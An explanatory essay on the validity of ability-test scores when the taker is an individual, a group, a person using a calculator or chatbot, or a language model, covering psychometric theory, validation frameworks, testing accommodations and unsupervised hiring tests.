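# Human ability tests taken by groups, people with tools and language models: when the scores keep their meaning

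## What an intelligence test score means for one person

An intelligence test is a fixed set of problems that an examiner gives to a person under standard conditions to estimate how well that person reasons, remembers or understands compared with other people. Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon published the first widely used one in Paris in 1905, and schools, clinics, armies and employers have relied on its successors ever since. For most of that history, the taker of the test, meaning whatever produces the answers, was one person working alone. Researchers now give the same kinds of problems to small groups who answer together, to people with software to help them, and to language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. The scores are reported on the same scales as before, but whether they mean the same thing depends on what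 gave a single person's score its meaning.

### From right answers to an IQ

Matrix-reasoning tests are one of the most common types of intelligence test. In an invented example, each of the test's 30 problems, or items, shows a three-by-three grid of figures with the bottom-right cell empty. Along a row, an arrow might turn by 90 degrees from cell to cell while the number of dots beside it grows. The test taker works out the rules and picks the missing figure from eight options. A woman called Anna gets 23 items right.

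A score of 23 means little by itself, since the items could all be easy. So the publisher first gives the test to a norm group, a sample that represents some population, usually people in one age band in one country. Suppose the norm group for Anna's age averaged 18 right answers, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 5. Anna's score is then (23 − 18) / 5 = 1 standard deviation above the average. Psychologists write this distance as z and convert it with the formula IQ = 100 + 15z, so Anna's IQ on this test is 115. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 84 percent of the norm group scored lower than she did.

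An IQ is thus a person's position relative to a particular group. If the norm group were engineering students who averaged 23, the same answers would give Anna an IQ of 100. A person with an IQ of 140 also doesn't have twice as much of anything as a person with an IQ of 70.

Anna would probably not get exactly 23 on a second version of the test next week, because she might sleep badly or make some lucky guesses. Reliability is the consistency of scores when the testing is repeated. Psychologists express it as a number between 0 and 1, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between people rather than chance. With a reliability of 0.90, the standard error of an IQ is 15 × √(1 − 0.90), or about 4.7 points, so the 95 percent band around Anna's 115 runs from roughly 106 to 124. High reliability doesn't prove that the test measures reasoning. If the figures were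 printed small enough, the scores would be very consistent but would depend mostly on eyesight.

Nobody observes reasoning ability directly. Psychologists call an attribute like this a construct. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, defined a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance".

### Why one number can stand for many tests

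The case for saying anything about intelligence from only thirty puzzles about arrows and dots goes back to 1904, when the English psychologist Charles Spearman compared schoolchildren's standing in their lessons with their ability to tell apart two nearly identical tones. Among the boys of one preparatory school who took music lessons, pitch discrimination correlated 0.66 with rank in Classics, 0.65 with French, 0.54 with English and 0.45 with mathematics. (A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 means no linear relation.) Musical talent, which people tended to regard as a separate gift, showed a similar pattern, correlating 0.63, 0.57, 0.51 and 0.51 with the same subjects.

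All the abilities Spearman measured there correlated positively with one another. This pattern is called the positive manifold, and *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* describes it as one of the most replicated findings in psychological science. The pattern is not logically necessary. Students who spend more time on Latin have less time for algebra, so scores in the two subjects could have been negatively correlated.

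Spearman proposed that every intellectual task draws on one general function and on something specific to that task, in proportions that differ from task to task. In factor analysis, the statistical method that grew out of this work, researchers start with a table of correlations between tests and look for a smaller number of unobserved dimensions, called factors, that would reproduce it. A test's loading on a factor is how strongly its scores depend on that factor. If there is only one factor, the correlation between any two tests should equal the product of their loadings.

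If the matrix test has a loading of 0.8, a vocabulary test 0.7 and a test of memory for digits 0.6, then matrices and vocabulary will correlate at 0.56, matrices and memory at 0.48, and vocabulary and memory at 0.42. The analyst sees only those three correlations but can calculate the matrix test's loading from them: 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64, and the square root of 0.64 is 0.8. The 0.64 is also the share of the variation in matrix scores that goes with the factor. The rest is specific to this test or due to chance. Three positive correlations like these will always fit a single factor, so the fit is not evidence for one. Ten tests have 45 correlations and only ten loadings to explain them, so a single factor may not fit.

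The general factor, or g, is the factor common to a whole battery of mental tests. In people, a single dimension typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variation in scores, according to Krakauer (2026) in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. (Strictly, this figure is for a first principal component, which is similar to a factor.) Some of the remaining variation also has a structure. For instance, tests of vocabulary and general knowledge correlate with each other more than g alone would explain.

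Psychologists therefore arrange abilities in a hierarchy. The most widely used version is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model, named after Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. It has g at the top, broad abilities below it and narrow abilities at the bottom. The broad abilities include fluid reasoning, which is solving new problems without help from earlier learning, and comprehension-knowledge, which is what a person has learned from schooling and culture. Others cover working memory, visual processing and processing speed. *General Ability Level Moderates Cognitive–Achievement Relations for Mathematics* lists about eight broad abilities and more than 80 narrow ones, whereas *Cognitive–Mathematics Relations* counts 17 broad ones. Psychologists are still revising the model. They recently split "long-term retrieval" into learning efficiency and retrieval fluency because the evidence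 suggested that these were two abilities.

Anna's test measures fluid reasoning. *A Log File Analysis on the Validity of Partial Solutions* notes that reasoning usually contributes more to g than any other broad ability. This is why a short matrix test can serve as a rough stand-in for a long battery. But if someone is particularly good with figures in grids, the score will overstate their general ability.

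### Whether g is a cause or a summary

Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g, the statistical finding that one factor summarises the correlations among test scores, from psychological g, a single ability that would explain that finding. The two are easy to confuse. Hardly anyone disputes psychometric g. Those who believe in psychological g have disagreed about what it is. Spearman thought of it as a mental energy, and *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g* lists mental speed among the later candidates.

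The founders of the CHC model disagreed about what g is. According to *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*, Horn considered g a statistical abstraction with no brain mechanism behind it. Carroll thought g might well reflect something biological, but he also wrote that it could be "merely a mathematical artifact".

Horn's position is more reasonable than it may sound, because a general factor can easily arise without a general ability. Godfrey Thomson made this point in 1916 with what is now called the sampling model. Suppose a mind has 1,000 small, independent processes, each of which varies equally from person to person, and a test score is the sum of the processes that the test draws on. The matrix test draws on 640 of them at random, the vocabulary test on 490 and the memory test on 360. Matrices and vocabulary will share about 314 processes, so their scores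 will correlate at 314 / √(640 × 490), which is 0.56. The correlations for the other two pairs are 0.48 and 0.42. The one-factor example gave the same three correlations, so an analyst would extract the same loadings, even though this mind has no general ability. Adding more tests to the battery leaves fewer processes common to all of them but does not change these correlations.

On this view, as *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* explains, the positive manifold is essentially an artifact of measurement. It would vanish if each test measured only one attribute, but building such tests appears to be impossible. Process overlap theory is a newer version that includes more psychology. Its premise, according to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, is that an item usually needs several processes, some general (such as the control of attention) and some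 specific to the kind of material, but no single process is needed for every item on every test.

Mutualism, which Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006, attributes the correlations between abilities to development. Abilities may start out unrelated and then strengthen one another. A child with a good memory learns words faster, and a larger vocabulary makes new material easier to remember. By adulthood, memory and vocabulary correlate, even without a common source.

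A table of correlations from a single occasion can't show which of the three accounts is right, because each can produce much the same table. On any of them, Anna's 115 is a reason to expect better than average results from her on other mental tests, because people who do well on one such test tend to do well on others. But each account explains this pattern by a fact about human beings, whether a shared ability, a shared stock of processes or a shared kind of childhood. A test taker that isn't human might not show the pattern at all.

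### Grounds for reading the score as an ability

Psychologists can't check Anna's score against a better measure of reasoning, the way a carpenter can check a ruler against a better ruler. Cronbach and Meehl took up this problem. Their term construct validity refers to how far evidence and theory support reading a score as a measure of a construct, such as reasoning. The support comes from what they called a nomological network, a system of laws that tie constructs to one another and to observations.

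Cronbach and Meehl compared the intelligence test to the thermometer. People first judged heat by touch, and they gave a column of mercury some trust because it roughly agreed with what they felt. It then proved more regular than touch, since samples of one material always melted at about the same reading, and later a theory of moving particles explained why mercury expands. By then nobody would have corrected a thermometer reading by touch. Trust in Binet's test grew in a similar way. Psychologists first valued it because children's scores tended to match their teachers' judgments. By 1955, Cronbach and Meehl observed, if three teachers complained that a child with an IQ of 135 was stupid, a psychologist would look for what had held back the child's schoolwork or misled the teachers.

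They also showed that the name given to a factor is provisional. In their example, an investigator builds an intelligence test from seven parts. Four of them (vocabulary, arithmetic, general information and similarities) correlate and yield "a huge first factor", while reaction time and two other simple tests drop out. The investigator concludes that intelligence is the manipulation of words. Then a block-building test, with instructions given in mime, loads heavily on the same factor, which casts doubt on the verbal interpretation. The correlations were sound throughout, but the investigator's idea of what they represented changed.

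In the United States, the national associations for educational research (AERA), psychology (APA) and educational measurement (NCME) have since codified the search for such evidence in their joint *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. The 2014 edition treats validity as a property of an interpretation of scores for a stated use, and the phrase "the validity of the test" as a mistake. The Standards distinguish five kinds of evidence, all of which apply to Anna's matrices.

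- **Content.** Experts compare the items with the domain that the test is supposed to cover. Thirty matrices sample reasoning with figures fairly well. They leave out reasoning with words and numbers, so they support "reasons well with figures" better than "is intelligent".
- **Response process.** Researchers study how takers reach their answers. A person may work out the rule, or may pick the option that looks most like all the others. Cronbach and Meehl cite a navy aptitude test that turned out, on study, to involve two different abilities, spatial visualization and mathematical reasoning.
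- **Internal structure.** Analysts check whether the items, or the tests in a battery, correlate as the theory of the construct requires. Consistency alone isn't enough, as the test in small print showed.
- **Relations to other variables.** Scores should correlate with other tests of reasoning and less with tests of other things. They should also predict a criterion, meaning an outcome outside the test, such as school grades or job performance. Coaching is informative here too: if it raises scores on the test and leaves schoolwork where it was, Cronbach and Meehl count that against the test.
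- **Consequences.** A firm that hires by the matrix test may find that it turns away most applicants over sixty. That fact alone doesn't undermine the reading of the scores. It does so if the cause lies in the small print, which would be a case of construct-irrelevant variance: differences in scores that come from something other than the construct.

Such correlations can put rough limits on how much of a score reflects the construct. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a supposed test of creativity, where creativity is defined as independent of knowledge. If the test correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, at least 16 percent of its reliable variation (0.40 squared) does not reflect creativity. If it correlates 0.60 with success at a laboratory problem that requires creativity, then tentatively at least 36 percent does. The share that reflects creativity is therefore between 36 and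 84 percent, a wide range that more studies would narrow.

### The conditions behind the evidence

Psychologists gathered nearly all of this evidence from individual people who each worked unaided, had not seen the items before, were trying to do well, and came from the population that the norm group represents. The meaning of a score depends on these conditions, but test reports rarely argue for them at length, because an examiner in a room with a person can mostly arrange them or notice when they fail. If Anna had gone through the same 30 items the night before, her 23 would partly reflect memory, and if she had been bored and clicking at random, a low score would not have measured her reasoning. Under the Standards, anyone who interprets a score in a way that nobody has validated must justify the new interpretation, with new evidence if necessary.

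A group does not meet the condition that one person takes the test, since its answers depend on who speaks up and whom the others believe. A general factor in the scores of groups (the "c factor") would need its own evidence. A person with a calculator, a search engine or a chatbot does not meet the condition of working unaided, since the tool may do the work that the item was meant to require. A language model's training text may have included the test items, and the model belongs to no population that a norm group represents. Comparing it with people therefore requires evidence of measurement invariance, which means that the test relates to its construct in the same way for both. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, lists difficulties specific to these models that classical validity theory leaves open: their answers can change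 with the wording of the question, their responses are not independent of one another, their behaviour changes over time, and they may have no stable traits to measure.

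## Stating what the score is supposed to show

A headline that a language model scored 115 on an IQ test could mean only that somebody gave the model thirty puzzles and counted the right answers. It could also mean that the writer believes the model reasons better than most people and would do well in an analyst's job. These readings need different evidence, so a tester should write down the intended one before looking at any evidence.

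The tester should also write down exactly who or what took the test. Three colleagues who discuss every item are a different test taker from the same three voting in silence, and a model that can run code is a different test taker from the same model without that option.

### Four claims and the evidence for each

Most statements about a score come down to one of four claims. From weakest to strongest, they are:

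1. The taker got this score.
2. The taker would do as well on new items of the same kind.
3. The taker has the ability that the test measures in people.
4. The taker will do what that ability predicts in people.

The list roughly matches the steps in argument-based validation, an approach that the measurement theorist Michael Kane developed. Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, asks testers to set out every inference that leads from the answers to the conclusion and to check the assumptions behind each one. The first inference, scoring, turns answers into a score. Generalisation extends the result from these items to others like them, and extrapolation extends it to performance outside the test. Often a decision follows, such as whom to hire. Kane likened the inferences to the spans of a bridge, because if one gives way, the others can't hold up the conclusion.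 It therefore makes sense to look for the weakest inference first.

To show that a taker got a certain score, a tester needs little more than a record of the items, the conditions and the marking. Even then the score can be wrong. For example, a marking program may reject a model's correct answer because it came in an unexpected format.

The claim about new items is mostly a matter of statistics and doesn't require a theory of reasoning. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) adapts Kane's approach to machine learning and gives three conditions that are together enough to support such a claim. The items must be independent of the taker (a model must not have trained on them, for instance), drawn at random from one pool, and numerous enough. Anna answered 23 of 30 items correctly, or 77 percent. If those items were drawn at random from a large pool, her success rate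 on the whole pool would probably lie between 62 and 92 percent. With the same success rate on 300 items, the range would shrink to between 72 and 81 percent.

The claim about ability does require a theory of what the test measures. Kane calls the tasks that a test might reasonably have included its universe of generalisation. *Reflections on a framework for validation five years on* contrasts this with the wider target domain, which includes every possible task related to the trait. For Anna's test, the universe is all the matrices that the publisher might have written, whereas the target domain would include following a legal argument or finding a fault in an engine. The matrices aren't a random sample of the target domain, so sampling statistics can't justify generalising from her score to those other tasks. Freiesleben and Zezulka ask for a theory that explains what the construct is and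 how it relates to other constructs, as well as test data that represent the behaviour the theory ties to it. If the theory and data come from people, a tester who applies them to another kind of test taker also needs evidence of measurement invariance.

The claim about prediction needs evidence about outcomes outside the test. For Anna, this would come from studies that compared people's scores with how they later did at work. A tester could run the same kind of study on fifty language models. If it found a strong correlation, the score would be useful for choosing between models, whatever the test measures in people, but this would be a new finding about models that the studies of people had not established.

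### A group score and a model score

Suppose that Anna and two colleagues take the matrix test together, agree on one answer to each item, and get 27 right. Their claim to the score is easy to establish. They would probably do about as well on new matrices, provided that the same three people take part and none of them had seen the original items. (One member's memory is enough to spoil an item for the whole group.)

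It's much less clear that the trio has a reasoning ability of its own. Suppose each member would solve 60 percent of the items alone, and their successes are independent. If the group adopts a right answer whenever at least one member finds it, the group will solve 1 − 0.4³, or 94 percent, which is about 28 items. If it goes by majority vote, it will solve only 65 percent, or about 19. Both figures would be somewhat lower in practice, because members tend to miss the same hard items. Still, the trio's score of 27 may depend as much on how it settles disagreements as on how well its members reason. Separating the two would take scores from many groups on many tasks, so a result from one group on one test usually supports only the claim about new items.

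*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes a dispute about language models' performance on letter-string analogies. In one item, ABC changes to ABE, and the taker must change MNO in the same way (to MNQ). Taylor Webb and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models could match or beat the average person on novel analogy problems, including these. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then found that the models did worse when the alphabet was shuffled, and concluded that they had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which the models did badly unless they had a tool such as a Python interpreter.

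Whether the original result holds up on new items depends on what "the same kind" covers. If the claim was about analogies in the ordinary alphabet, the shuffled items don't bear on it. If it was about analogies in any ordered set of letters, the models fell short, and giving them an interpreter changes the taker. Model results often stall here, before anyone gets to the question of ability, because the tester never said which items the claim covered. (The models in this dispute date from 2024 or earlier, so it is a poor guide to what current ones can do.)

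### The case against giving human tests to AI

Doubts about giving human ability tests to machines are older than language models. In 2011 the psychologist Douglas Detterman challenged AI researchers to try their systems on IQ tests. David Dowe and José Hernández-Orallo answered in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (2012) that fairly simple programs could already pass some of these tests, so the tests were a poor guide to machine intelligence. They wanted any test for machines to start from a mathematical definition of what it measures.

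In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) make a broader case, starting with how psychologists build a test. Psychologists study how people behave, propose a trait that would explain the differences, and write items that should reflect it. They then give the items to a sample from a defined population and estimate how strongly each item depends on the trait. They score individuals and predict what members of that population will do only after these steps. Giving the finished test to a language model also produces a score, but the score alone doesn't show that the model has the trait, just as a number from a heart-rate monitor on a robot's arm wouldn't show that the robot has a heartbeat.

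One problem is population mismatch. The model doesn't belong to the population that supplied the sample, so the loadings may not hold for it. Sühr and colleagues give the example of a personality item that asks whether the taker "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things". Its loading on open-mindedness was 0.60 in people but 0.25 across 100 runs of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. So the trait accounts for about 36 percent of the variation in people's answers but only about 6 percent in the model's.

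The other problem is construct mismatch, which could remain even if the loadings agreed. Psychologists derived their traits from the behaviour of people, who have bodies and social lives, and the regularities worth naming in a language model's behaviour may be different.

Sühr and colleagues therefore call it an ontological error, or an error about what exists, to treat a model's score as a measurement of the human trait without validating the test again for models. The term fits the definition of validity they take from the psychologist Denny Borsboom and colleagues, under which a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Reading a model's IQ as its intelligence assumes that both conditions hold for the model.

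This is convincing as a demand for evidence, but "ontological error" seems too strong. Everybody knows that a robot has no pulse, but people disagree about whether a model can reason. Sühr and colleagues accept that nobody can prove that language models lack personality. Their argument shows that the usual reading lacks support, but that reading could still be true.

The personality example also applies only partly to ability tests. A personality item has no right answer, and many questionnaires word some items in reverse, so a model that always picks the same option can score close to the human average. On Anna's matrices, which have eight options each, the same habit would score about 4 out of 30. A high score on an ability test therefore needs a different explanation, which may be that the model had memorised the items.

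The argument is most persuasive about prediction. Sühr and colleagues mention GPT-4's bar exam result alongside a case in which a US judge sanctioned three lawyers for citing court decisions that an AI had invented. They give no evidence that the lawyers trusted the AI because of an exam score. But a client can normally expect someone who has passed the bar exam not to make up cases, and the AI's users evidently couldn't expect that of the AI.

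### Doing without the human trait

One reply is to treat the test as a sample of performance and make no claim about traits. An employer who gives applicants a typing test doesn't need a theory of typing ability, because the test is a piece of the job. Similarly, *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a model's capability as a stable pattern of performance across groups of similar items. On this definition, one failed item is not enough to show that a model lacks a capability, since the wording may have been ambiguous.

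This reply works for the claim about new items, but only roughly. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe how Benjamin Recht and colleagues rebuilt ImageNet, a test of image recognition, by imitating the original way of collecting pictures. Models did about 11 to 14 percent worse on the new pictures, but their ranking stayed the same. Sühr and colleagues accept using benchmarks (standard test sets for AI) to rank models in this way. They add that the rankings are stable only among models with the same training data, so they don't justify ranking a model against people.

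The bigger limitation is that no job consists of completing matrices. Psychologists care about matrix scores because, in people, they correlate with many other things. A tester who no longer claims that the score measures a trait can still safely say that a model is good at matrices, but that claim is not very interesting.

The functional reply keeps the ability and defines it by what the taker can do. Millière and Rathkopf use the example of addition. A system that looks up sums in a memorised table can't really add, because it fails on any sum outside the table, but one that has learned a general method can, even if no human adds that way. Millière and Rathkopf call it "mechanistic chauvinism" to dismiss such a method just because it differs from ours. They also point out that if the definition of an ability included its physical basis in people, no computer could have it, and we would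 know that without an experiment. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026) takes the functional approach to 14 capabilities of language models, defining each by observable behaviour and making no claims about internal mechanisms.

This answers construct mismatch well. It can even satisfy Borsboom's definition, because if a general method of addition exists inside the model and produces the right sums, then the attribute exists and causes the scores. But it does not address population mismatch. A model might solve the matrices by a shortcut that few people use, and only a study of models would reveal this.

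Addition is also an unusually easy case, since everyone agrees on the right answer for any two numbers. Fluid reasoning has no such specification, and psychologists identify it partly by how people's scores on different tests vary together. Someone who defines reasoning by function has to decide which problems count, and may end up defining a different ability from the one the test measures in people. The definition also gives no basis for predicting what else a model can do. A model could reason well by this standard and still lose track of what a user told it an hour earlier.

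### Which account of validity suits language models

This dispute comes from different ideas of what makes a test valid. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares Borsboom's causal account, Messick and Kane's inferential account, and Cronbach and Meehl's account, in which a construct gets its meaning from its place in a nomological network.

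Freiesleben thinks the causal account is too demanding. It requires reasoning to exist inside a model as a real cause of its answers, and researchers who study models' internals have mainly found mechanisms for narrower things, such as addition or facts about Paris. He also objects that the inferential account provides a way to check whether the evidence supports an interpretation but gives little help in saying what "reasoning" means. Kane accepted that inferences about theoretical constructs typically need to rest on a nomological network. So the accounts are partly complementary, and Freiesleben used Kane's in earlier work with Zezulka.

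A well-known objection to the network account, raised by Borsboom and colleagues, is that few psychological terms, if any, have a network rich enough to pin down their meaning. Freiesleben replies that this may be a practical problem with human subjects, who won't sit through hundreds of tests. Researchers can give that many to a language model.

Under his proposal, a researcher starts with the network and then writes the tests. For reasoning, he suggests borrowing the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, in which reasoning covers narrower tasks such as continuing number sequences and solving syllogisms. The researcher builds a benchmark for each task, checks that it agrees with other benchmarks for the same task, and combines the results into a reasoning score. The researcher then compares scores across many models. Reasoning should correlate with working memory, as it does in people, but not with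 abilities that the theory keeps separate, such as emotional intelligence.

These correlations may be hard to interpret. Sühr and colleagues point out that the thousands of models on one public leaderboard descend from very few original ones, and that benchmarks may correlate simply because models trained with more computation do better on all of them. In that case, reasoning and working memory scores would rise together across models even if the two abilities weren't connected in the way the theory says.

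Freiesleben also concedes that the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model is a theory of human cognition. He would start from it anyway, because people will understand "reasoning" in its human sense whatever researchers intend. But he cites studies that suggest a model can reason very well and have a poor working memory, which doesn't fit the theory. Either the tests are bad or the human network is wrong for models. Freiesleben would usually suspect the tests first, since benchmark design is still immature. This is reasonable for now, but a researcher who blamed the tests every time would never discover that models are organised differently from people. Changing the network, however, would also change what "reasoning" means, so a high score would no longer show that the model has the ability that the test measures in people.

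## People who take the test with tools

A person who takes an ability test with a calculator or a chatbot still comes from the population that the norm group represents, so population mismatch is less of a worry than it is for a language model. But the tool changes how much of the work in each item the person still has to do.

Suppose Anna takes a new set of 30 matrices with a chatbot open in another window and gets 28 right, up from 23. A tester who wants to know how well Anna reasons will treat the chatbot as a source of construct-irrelevant variance, and must either bar it or disregard the score. A tester can also treat Anna and the chatbot together as the test taker, in which case 28 is a legitimate score for the pair but not for Anna alone.

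Whether she broke a rule is a separate matter. Dawson and colleagues (2024) argue that cheating is a problem because the university can no longer vouch for what each student has learned. Help that the rules allow can cause the same problem. But some tools make a score more informative about the person, as glasses would if the matrices were in small print. The effect of a tool depends on whether it does any of the work that the test is meant to measure.

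### One item with and without a calculator

An arithmetic item might ask how many pencils a school gets if it orders 36 boxes of 47. The test taker first has to see that the problem calls for multiplication. Without a calculator, they then work out 47 × 30 = 1,410, hold that in mind or on paper, work out 47 × 6 = 282, and add the two to get 1,692. With a calculator, they still have to recognize that they need to multiply, but they no longer have to do the arithmetic themselves.

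Calculators can reverse the ranking of two people. Ben chooses the right operation on 90 percent of such items but calculates correctly only 60 percent of the time. Carla's figures are 70 and 95 percent. If the two stages are independent, Ben solves 54 percent of the items unaided and Carla about 67 percent. With calculators and no typing errors, Ben solves 90 percent and Carla 70. Their abilities haven't changed, but the items now measure only whether people can choose the right operation. If an item were simply "47 × 36", it would measure almost nothing but typing once people had calculators.

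American testers faced this problem when they prepared to allow calculators on the SAT, the university admissions test. In *Optional Use of Calculators on a Mathematical Test*, Dorans and Lawrence (1994) identified items that measured quite different skills once people had a calculator, which made them unsuitable for the new test. They also found a problem with comparing scores across versions of the test, which testers do using anchor items that takers of both versions answer. If only one group has calculators, the anchor items may be easier for that group, which will then look more able than it is. Both groups therefore have to answer the anchor items under the same conditions.

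Calculators did not always have large effects on scores. In *Effects of Calculator Availability on GRE Quantitative Questions*, a study of the graduate school admission test, Bridgeman, Cline and Levin (2008) concluded that adding about four percentage points to the share of correct answers would account for the calculator's effect on the items likely to be affected, and that most items needed no adjustment. But a calculator only does the arithmetic, while a chatbot can read the question about the pencils and do both stages.

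### Lessons from disability accommodations

Schools have a longer record of changing test conditions for some people and not others. Lovett's *Testing Accommodations for Students with Disabilities* describes accommodations as changes to how a test is given, such as extra time, a private room or having the text read aloud, that keep its content the same. The aim is to remove an obstacle unrelated to what the test is meant to measure. Sireci's *Validity Issues in Accommodating Reading Tests* calls an accommodated standardized test the "ultimate psychometric oxymoron", because the point of a standardized test is that everyone takes it in the same way.

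For years researchers judged accommodations by the interaction hypothesis, under which a fair accommodation raises the scores of those who need it and does little or nothing for anyone else. Suppose extra time raises the average score of students with dyslexia from 14 to 18 points. If other students average 20 with or without it, the accommodation is fair by this standard. If their average rises to 24, giving extra time only to some students is unfair.

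The hypothesis did not hold up well. Stephen Sireci and colleagues reviewed 38 empirical studies for the National Research Council's *Keeping Score for All* (2004). Of the 14 that were experiments on students with disabilities, six showed the predicted pattern, two partly showed it and six did not. In four of the six that did not, the students with disabilities gained nothing, and in the other two all students gained. The reviewers judged the hypothesis "on shaky ground", mainly because students without disabilities usually benefit too, especially from extra time. They suggested a weaker version, in which the students who need the accommodation only have to gain more than the rest.

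Even an accommodation that clearly passes may change what a test measures, as the National Research Council showed with an invented spelling test. In its example, students may ask for a dictionary, which raises the scores of those still learning English but not those of native speakers. The accommodation passes, but the test no longer measures spelling. Similarly, a document from the National Assessment Governing Board, which sets policy for the main US survey of school achievement, advises against combining ordinary reading scores with scores from students who had the reading test read to them.

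Comparing scores with measures outside the test gives better evidence. In the 1980s, researchers compared SAT scores with later college grades. Most accommodated scores were roughly comparable to standard ones, but some students who reported learning disabilities had received up to 12 hours for a test that normally took about three. Their college grades were lower than their SAT scores predicted, and the gap grew with the amount of extra time. Their high-school grades had predicted their college work accurately, so the generous time limits probably inflated their SAT scores. Assisted scores need the same kind of check, to see whether they relate to outside measures the way unassisted scores do.

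### Scores with an AI assistant

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 100 people ten hard matrix puzzles each, much like Anna's. Twenty people worked alone and got 24.6 percent right. The other 80, in four groups of 20, saw an AI's answer to every puzzle, and some groups also saw an explanation or a list of probabilities. These four groups averaged between 53.5 and 60.5 percent. The researchers had chosen the puzzles so that the AI was right on exactly six of the ten. Someone who copied every answer would therefore have scored 60 percent, about the same as the best group.

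An assisted score of this kind depends on how often people accept the AI's answer when it is right and how often they find the correct answer when the AI is wrong. In the group that saw written explanations, these rates were 84.2 and 16.2 percent, so the score was 0.6 × 84.2 + 0.4 × 16.2, or about 57 percent. Neither rate measures the ability to solve matrices, though a person who reasons well should find it easier to spot a wrong answer.

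People did better on logical reasoning problems from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. With written explanations from the AI, they corrected 47.5 percent of its errors and scored 72.5 percent, well above the AI's 60. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes two other LSAT studies, with 246 and 452 participants, that had less encouraging results. In the first, people with a language model scored about 3 points above the norm on the LSAT scale but overestimated their own scores by about 4 points. PsyPost's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* reports that, in what appear to be the same studies, the AI alone outscored the people using it.

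As the AI gets better, assisted scores become a weaker measure of the person's ability. Imagine two people who always accept the AI's correct answers. One also fixes half of its mistakes, and the other fixes none. If the AI is right 60 percent of the time, they score 80 and 60 percent. If it is right 95 percent of the time, they score 97.5 and 95 percent, a gap too small for a short test to detect reliably. Help from weaker tools could lower scores. In an experiment reported in *From Helping Hand to Stumbling Block* (2024), ChatGPT's help lowered people's mathematics scores, mainly because the less able participants couldn't tell its wrong answers from right ones.

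### Hiring tests without supervision

Many employers let applicants take ability tests at home. Most of the evidence supporting this practice predates chatbots. For example, *Comparing proctored and unproctored cognitive ability testing in high-stakes personnel selection* reports that unsupervised batteries agreed with other measures of general ability about as well as supervised ones. Hickman, Dunlop and Wolf (2024), in *The performance of large language models on quantitative and verbal ability tests*, point out that an applicant who wanted to cheat used to need a friend who was able, willing and free at the time. They found that GPT-4 scored above the 90th percentile on a commercial verbal test but very poorly on number series. The number-series result soon went out of date. Shaban, Rose and Reid, in *Many cheat, few succeed*, report that GPT-4 reached only the 12th percentile on a commercial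 quantitative test in 2024, and that OpenAI's o1 reached the 95th a few months later.

It is less clear how many applicants use such help. In *Testing After ChatGPT*, Dabdoub and Pool looked for a rise in real applicants' scores on two cognitive tests and one personality test after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and found changes close to zero. The assessment company Deeper Signals says the data covered more than a million applicants over the 27 months before and after the release. It adds that the format of the tests, including a time limit on one of them, made it difficult to copy questions into a chatbot.

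This is good evidence against mass cheating on those tests up to early 2025, but it doesn't show that the ranking of applicants was reliable. Suppose that 5 percent of applicants, spread evenly across the range of ability, each gain one standard deviation by cheating. The average rises by only 0.05 standard deviations. But employers hire from the top, and these applicants now make up about 17 percent of everyone above the score that used to mark the top tenth.

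Test vendors report somewhat larger effects. Psytech SA matched 7,358 pairs of candidates on sex, age, education and country, and found that those not monitored by camera scored an average of 0.7 points higher on the verbal test and 1.5 points higher on the numerical one. The gap was smaller on abstract figures, which are harder to type into a chatbot. The company estimates that 5 to 9 percent of unmonitored candidates get help that materially changes their score, but this is hard to reconcile with the numerical gap. If the numerical test is out of 20, as it was at another of the company's clients, and 9 percent of candidates caused the whole gap, each would have had to gain almost 17 points. An average candidate couldn't gain that much, since the average score at that client was about 10. Either more people got a little help or the candidates differed in ways that the matching missed. Psytech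 also promotes monitoring technology, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

In *Candidate generative AI use in pre-hire employment assessments*, Robie, Wingate and colleagues (2026) asked applicants directly about their use of generative AI. Of the 5,675 surveyed in 2024, fewer than 3 percent admitted to using it alone, and up to 19 percent admitted to using it together with tools such as search engines. Reported use was higher among another 3,356 applicants surveyed in 2025, but it was not systematically related to applicants' scores for job fit. Applicants may well under-report their use, because admitting it could lose them a job.

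Researchers need supervised and unsupervised scores from the same people to see how unsupervised testing changes their ranking. University courses provide some, though they test knowledge of a subject and not general ability. *Unmonitored Online Exams* (Lannin, Flinn and colleagues, 2025) compares two years of a psychology course in which all students took the same in-person exams during term. In 2022, 153 students took the final in person, and their scores correlated strongly with their earlier results. In 2023, 160 students took it online and unsupervised. Their scores were higher but correlated only weakly with their earlier results. Whether students took the final in person or online predicted their scores better than their earlier results did. The study can't separate the effect of chatbots from that of notes or friends, but the online final had largely stopped ranking students by what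 they knew.

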